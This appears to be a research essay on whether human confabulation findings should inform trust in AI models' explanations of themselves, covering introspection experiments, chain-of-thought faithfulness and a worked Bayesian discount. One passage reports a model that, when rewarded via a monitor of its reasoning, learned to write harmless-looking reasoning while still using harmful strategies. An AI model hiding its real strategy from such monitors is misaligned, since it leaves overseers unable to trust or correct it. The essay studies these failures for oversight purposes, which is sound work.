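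Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence on the other side, because they stopped the injection before asking the question. When the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, it was right almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". So some information about the concept remains after the injection ends. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a lingering trace can make a word more likely without the model recognising where it came from.

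They also compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people make up explanations when they lack access to their own mental processes. The comparison fits the models' guesses better than their detections. A model that guesses "apple" is also making something up, though it uses a stock word rather than a theory about what causes such experiences. But correctly detecting an injection requires information that nobody could get from reading the conversation, and the 1977 paper describes no such ability.

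Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt even the detections. They found that models can't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the input text, and suggest that the models detect anomalies of any kind. They also re-examined an earlier test in which models predicted labels calculated from their own internal activity. In this observer comparison, simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well as the models, so the test hadn't shown that the models had private access to that activity.

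Lindsey had tried to separate the two sources by injecting a word while a model read an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models he tested could often both copy the sentence exactly and, when asked what word they were thinking about, give one related to the injection, so they were not simply mistaking the injected word for part of the text. But naming a word that comes to mind is easier than judging whether it came from inside or outside. *Did I See It or Think It?*, a November 2026 study of six models that process images, sets a stricter task. Its researchers inject a concept while the model looks at a picture of something else, for example "airplane" during a picture of a laptop. The model has to name what it sees, report whether there was an injection and name the injected concept.

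Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the anomaly is internal and causes the report. Someone who feels feverish has learned something about their own body, even if they can't tell flu from food poisoning. That seems right for experiments where the text stays the same and only the internal activity changes. But if the same person also reports a fever whenever the room is hot, a doctor can no longer tell from the report whether the cause is internal, which is the confusion Singh's team found.

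## How much the human evidence should count in judging an AI's stated reasons

Suppose an AI model screens job applications, recommends one candidate over another, and says it chose her because of her experience. Nobody has tested how accurately this model explains its choices. An employer who knows the human research might distrust the explanation because of the stocking and swapped-photograph experiments, or give it some credit because people explained their choices of imaginary homes quite well. Perhaps the employer can learn nothing about a language model from any of these experiments.

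### Three views of the analogy

Barez and colleagues treat human confabulation as a warning about chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They argue that nobody should take this reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that mention chain-of-thought, and it labeled 21.7% as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps truly describe how the model works. Among medical papers the figure was 40%, though that is only 14 of 35 papers.

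Barez and colleagues use the human evidence only as an analogy, in an appendix, and base their main argument on tests of models. In one test, researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. But the figures don't depend on the 1977 paper, and would stand even if all its experiments turned out to be wrong.

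The analogy can also be used to defend models, since people rationalise too and we still listen to them. Barez and colleagues reject this defence for three reasons. We can check people's accounts against documents and licences, while users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can push a model to keep an aim out of its written reasoning, which doesn't normally happen to people. And researchers are allowed to examine a model's internal activity, whereas law and morality forbid us to inspect people's thoughts at will. The first reason is more about how people currently use models than about how models differ from people, but the other two are real differences.

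Timing also weakens the analogy. Nisbett and Wilson asked people for reasons after they had chosen, but a model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and on a hard problem it may need those steps to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and propose measuring which kinds of task require the written steps.

Other researchers take human accuracy as a sign that self-report is worth measuring and improving. Plunkett and colleagues present asking a model about itself as a third way to study it, besides observing its behaviour and examining its internal workings. They note that people can sometimes explain their decisions accurately, citing the 2025 home and film experiments alongside the 1977 paper, and compare their trained models' accuracy with the human correlation of 0.80. The human figure gives them a standard to aim for but no reason to expect that an untested model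 will reach it.

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, consider what models say about their own pain, desires and consciousness. They think a current model's statement that it is in pain is very weak evidence, because the model may be imitating people or repeating what its trainers rewarded. But self-reports are our main evidence about such states in people, so Perez and Long propose making a model's reports more trustworthy. Researchers would train it on questions about itself that they can check, such as whether it can do a certain task or which part of a text most influenced its answer. They would then test it on whole categories of question left out of the training. If it answered those accurately too, they would have some reason to trust its answers to questions that nobody can check.

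Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, object that even if this training worked, it might produce a "mysterious" ability, and researchers wouldn't know which internal states the reports came from. They take no position on human introspection, but propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

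A third view is that the mechanisms differ too much for human results to carry over, so only direct tests count. Ferrara points out that psychologists can't set a particular internal state in a person and then ask about it, and argues that anyone who relies on a model's reports should check them against its internal activity. Šekrst and Geld also say that the human and machine mechanisms differ, but they take a lesson about method from choice blindness. The Lund team could tell that an explanation didn't fit the original choice because they had recorded that choice independently of what the person said. Researchers who study models need an independent record too. On this view, they can copy psychology's procedure but can't apply its human error rates to models.

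Advocates of all three views want models tested. They disagree about what to assume when a model hasn't been tested or when no test exists for the question.

### How AI papers cite the psychology

Writers on AI handle the human findings with varying care. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori writes that Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated that healthy people routinely confabulate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites them for experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices. Barez and colleagues describe the findings similarly. Ferrara is more cautious and says only that people can confabulate their reports and can fail to notice when their choice has been swapped. Plunkett and colleagues cite evidence on both sides.

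Šekrst and Geld give the fullest account. They mention Smith and Miller's objection that the 1977 paper compared individual reports with group averages, but reply that this matters less for their purpose because they need only the weaker claim that a coherent report may be inaccurate. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to study choice blindness. People's reports drew on both their own evidence about the decision and the feedback they received, and misleading feedback had more influence when their own evidence was weak. This suggests that self-reports mix access and reconstruction, which neither side of the original debate had emphasised.

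None of these passages mentions that the insomnia and snake experiments failed to replicate, or that the 2024 study of dissonance found no effect of choice, although part of the 1977 argument rested on such experiments. Six papers are far too few to show how the field cites this research. The claim that people sometimes give false reasons sincerely still has good evidence, including the two-cord puzzle and the remark about the earrings. The omission matters more for the claim that people do so routinely, because none of the classic experiments measured how often people's everyday explanations are false.

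### Learning to explain from human text

A language model learns from text that people wrote, including their explanations of why they did things. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, many of those explanations express shared theories of behaviour, and a model will learn those theories too. It may then explain its own output much as an outside observer would explain a person's choice.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model described jotting down words, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no way to read aloud. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating how people describe writing.

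A model can learn to give false accounts of itself from accurate human explanations as easily as from inaccurate ones. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 and says that she carried the one is probably right. Claude gave the same explanation, but it was wrong because Claude had reached the answer by a different method.

Comșa and Shanahan's second example asks about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. People have no such setting, so the model can't answer just by imitating how they describe themselves. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH".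 It wasn't always right, but in these cases the setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer, so Comșa and Shanahan count the reports as introspection.

If introspection requires a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack, these reports aren't introspection. Anyone who read the two sentences could have guessed the temperatures, just as anyone in the room could see the scowl of the person looking in the mirror. The reports are still accurate and useful, but they give an employer no reason to ask the model instead of reading its output.

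Perez and Long suggest a way to measure how much a model's reports about itself come from its training text. Researchers would train two versions of the model, one on questions about itself, such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", and the other on matching questions about the world, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If the first version then said twice as often as the second that it had desires, something beyond general knowledge would probably have influenced its answers. That influence could be a side effect of the training, so the comparison would not prove that the model had desires.

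### Fresh copies and rewarded answers

Memory is the clearest difference between people and models in the swap experiments, since a person has to remember the earlier choice and a model can usually reread it. Relying on a written record also means that the model may be explaining another model's choice. Comșa and Shanahan note that a model given the record of another model's conversation would carry on as if the words were its own, so they consider only reports that a model makes within a single response.

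The lack of lasting memory also helps experimenters. In the job-applicant study, no reader could judge the file both with and without the spilled coffee, but a researcher can give a model the file with the coffee and then give a fresh copy the file without it. If the model picks its words partly at random, a few dozen runs of each version will show how much the coffee matters to that model.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes letting models do this themselves. Models are very poor at estimating what they would have decided without a biasing piece of information. But a model that can send questions to a copy of itself can leave the information out and see what the copy decides. People can't consult a copy of themselves that never heard about the coffee. The employer could check the claim about experience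 the same way, by changing the candidates' years of experience and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

Training makes the human evidence harder to apply, because developers can reward or penalise what a model says about itself. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker's group at OpenAI, which trained a model using a reward that depended partly on a check of its written reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to use harmful strategies. Something similar could happen by accident if a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and the penalty also applies to its written reasoning. The model might stop mentioning shortcuts while taking as many as before, and anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would wrongly conclude that its behaviour had improved.

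People also learn from childhood which reasons others will accept, so the difference is partly one of degree. But participants in the choice experiments had not been corrected thousands of times on the kind of answer the experimenters were studying. Training can also improve self-reports, as it did in Plunkett's experiments when the researchers trained models on examples of correct reports. The effect depends largely on whether trainers compare a report with the truth or only with what they want to hear. The next version of a model may report differently, so researchers need to repeat the tests after further training.

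### Known internal states

The biggest advantage of direct tests is that researchers can change a model's internal activity and know exactly what they changed, but the results can be as hard to interpret as the human ones. One of Ferrara's eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, always answered that nothing had changed, but it reported lower confidence in that answer when he had altered its activity. Its confidence distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.647, where guessing would give 0.5. This resembles the Tübingen participants whose pupils widened at swaps they didn't report. In both cases the change had a measurable effect, but we can't tell whether the person or the model noticed it. The alteration may have made Qwen less sure of whatever it wrote.

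Direct tests also need good controls. Singh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did better on Lindsey's original injection test than the Claude model he had tested, with very few false alarms. But it often reported an injection when they had tampered only with the prompt. They don't conclude that the model can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to tell injections from prompt tampering.

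A researcher might hope to avoid self-report by translating a model's internal activity into English. Natural language autoencoders do this with two adapted copies of the model. One turns an internal state into a description, and the other estimates the state from that description. Training rewards both copies when the estimate is close to the original state.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this reward doesn't require a true explanation. Suppose a description says that a state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to identify the state, the second half could be false without lowering the score. They recommend keeping the two halves apart and treating the second as a guess until someone has altered the state and checked whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

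Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested such tools on tasks that included detecting whether a hint had misled a model. Scores on every task improved early in training, but some fell with longer training. A tool for checking a model's explanations therefore has to be tested too, and more training doesn't guarantee that it will pass.

### A worked discount

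These differences are reasons to give the human evidence less weight, but they don't determine how much less. A simple calculation shows when the amount matters. Suppose someone wants to predict how often an untested model will object when a user wrongly says it chose the answer it rejected. Their only evidence is the 2005 card experiment, in which people reported 13% of the swaps as they happened.

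Treat that result as 100 human trials with 13 detections, and let each human trial count as a fraction *w* of a trial on the model. Before any evidence, assume that every detection rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and it has the same effect as starting with two imaginary trials, one detected and one missed. If the model then detects *k* swaps in *n* trials of its own, its expected detection rate is

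(1 + 13*w* + *k*) ÷ (2 + 100*w* + *n*)

If each human trial counts one twentieth as much as a model trial, the 100 human trials count as 5, with 0.65 detections. The expected rate for the untested model is then 1.65 ÷ 7, or about 24%. If the model accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time in Wu's experiment, it would detect 197 of 200 swaps. That result would raise the expected rate to 198.65 ÷ 207, or about 96%.

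| Weight of each human trial | Before testing | After 20 trials, all detected | After 200 trials, 197 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 28% | 70% |
| 1/5 | 16% | 56% | 90% |
| 1/20 | 24% | 80% | 96% |
| 1/100 | 38% | 92% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 98% |

The discount matters a great deal before testing and still matters after 20 trials. After 200, only someone who counts human evidence almost as heavily as evidence from the model itself will have an estimate far from the measured rate of 98.5%. The choice of human experiment also matters less as trials accumulate. If we replace the 13% with the 60% that the Tübingen team found for faces, and keep the weight at one twentieth, the estimate rises from 24% to 57% before testing, but only from 96% to 97% after 200 trials.

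The weight of one twentieth is a judgement. The human data can't determine the right number, but results from other models can help. All fifteen models Wu tested rejected the calm false statement at least two thirds of the time, so 13% would have been a poor forecast for any of them. Those fifteen results are a better starting point for predicting how a sixteenth model will do on the same task, and the card experiment should get very little weight.

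Trials on the model itself may also deserve less weight if the conditions change. DeepSeek-R1 rejected almost every false statement after writing out its reasons, but only about half after answering with a single letter. Two hundred trials of the first kind would have been a very misleading guide to the second.

Even a perfectly measured detection rate doesn't show how often a model's ordinary explanations are true, because a model, like a person, can detect a swap and still misstate the reasons for its original choice. To learn how often the hiring model's explanations are false, a researcher has to test the explanations themselves, for example by changing details of an application and checking whether the model cites the details that altered its recommendation.

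### Wanting something for its own sake

The calculation is reassuring because direct evidence soon outweighs the guess about the discount. But some self-reports are much harder to check. For example, a model that keeps a company's accounts might say it wants the records to be accurate for their own sake, not to win its users' approval.

The human experiments provide almost no evidence about such a claim. In the 2025 study, people reported quite accurately how much the size of a home had influenced their choices. But someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 may love having space or may plan to sell the home at a profit. The same weight fits both motives, so the correlation of 0.80 doesn't show that people can tell their ends from their means. Plunkett's results for models have the same limit. The 13% from the card experiment is even less relevant, since noticing a swapped photograph has nothing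 to do with why someone wants accurate records.

The model's statement isn't worth much by itself either. Many people have written that they value honesty for its own sake, and trainers may reward a model for saying so. Perez and Long propose questions such as whether the model has ever continued an activity that no longer served any explicit objective, and they advise asking leading questions in both directions. If the accounting model agrees with one user that it cares about accuracy for its own sake, and with another that it only wants approval, we learn very little about its motives from its answers.

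A better test separates accuracy from approval. A researcher could tell one fresh copy of the model that its users will be pleased with accurate figures, and another that its users would prefer flattering ones. If the second copy gives less accurate figures, its concern for accuracy depended on approval. If its figures stay accurate, immediate approval probably wasn't the goal, but the model may still want accuracy as a means to something else, such as avoiding correction by its developers. It may also have a fixed habit rather than a want, or it may have recognised the test. The researcher can rule out other motives one at a time, but only those that someone has thought of.

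Researchers could also build models whose motives they know. They might train 50 models to keep accurate records whether or not it brings approval and 50 to do so only when it does, confirm the difference from their behaviour, and then ask each model why it keeps accurate records. If every model claimed to value accuracy for its own sake, 50 of the 100 would be right. A score of 80 would therefore suggest that the reports contain information about the models' motives.

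The accounting model had a different training history, so the company has to discount this result, which it can do with the same formula. The chance that the accounting model's answer is correct is about 79% if the result gets full weight, 71% at one twentieth, and 60% at one hundredth. With the swaps, 200 trials on the model itself made the choice of discount almost irrelevant. Here there are no such trials to add, because nobody knows the accounting model's real aims and so nobody can mark its answers. Šekrst and Geld likewise point out that researchers know the truth about a model's hidden aim only when someone planted it.

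The company can still test whether the records stay accurate when accuracy would earn the model less approval. The test doesn't establish the model's motives, but it is better evidence of whether to trust the accounts than the model's own explanation.
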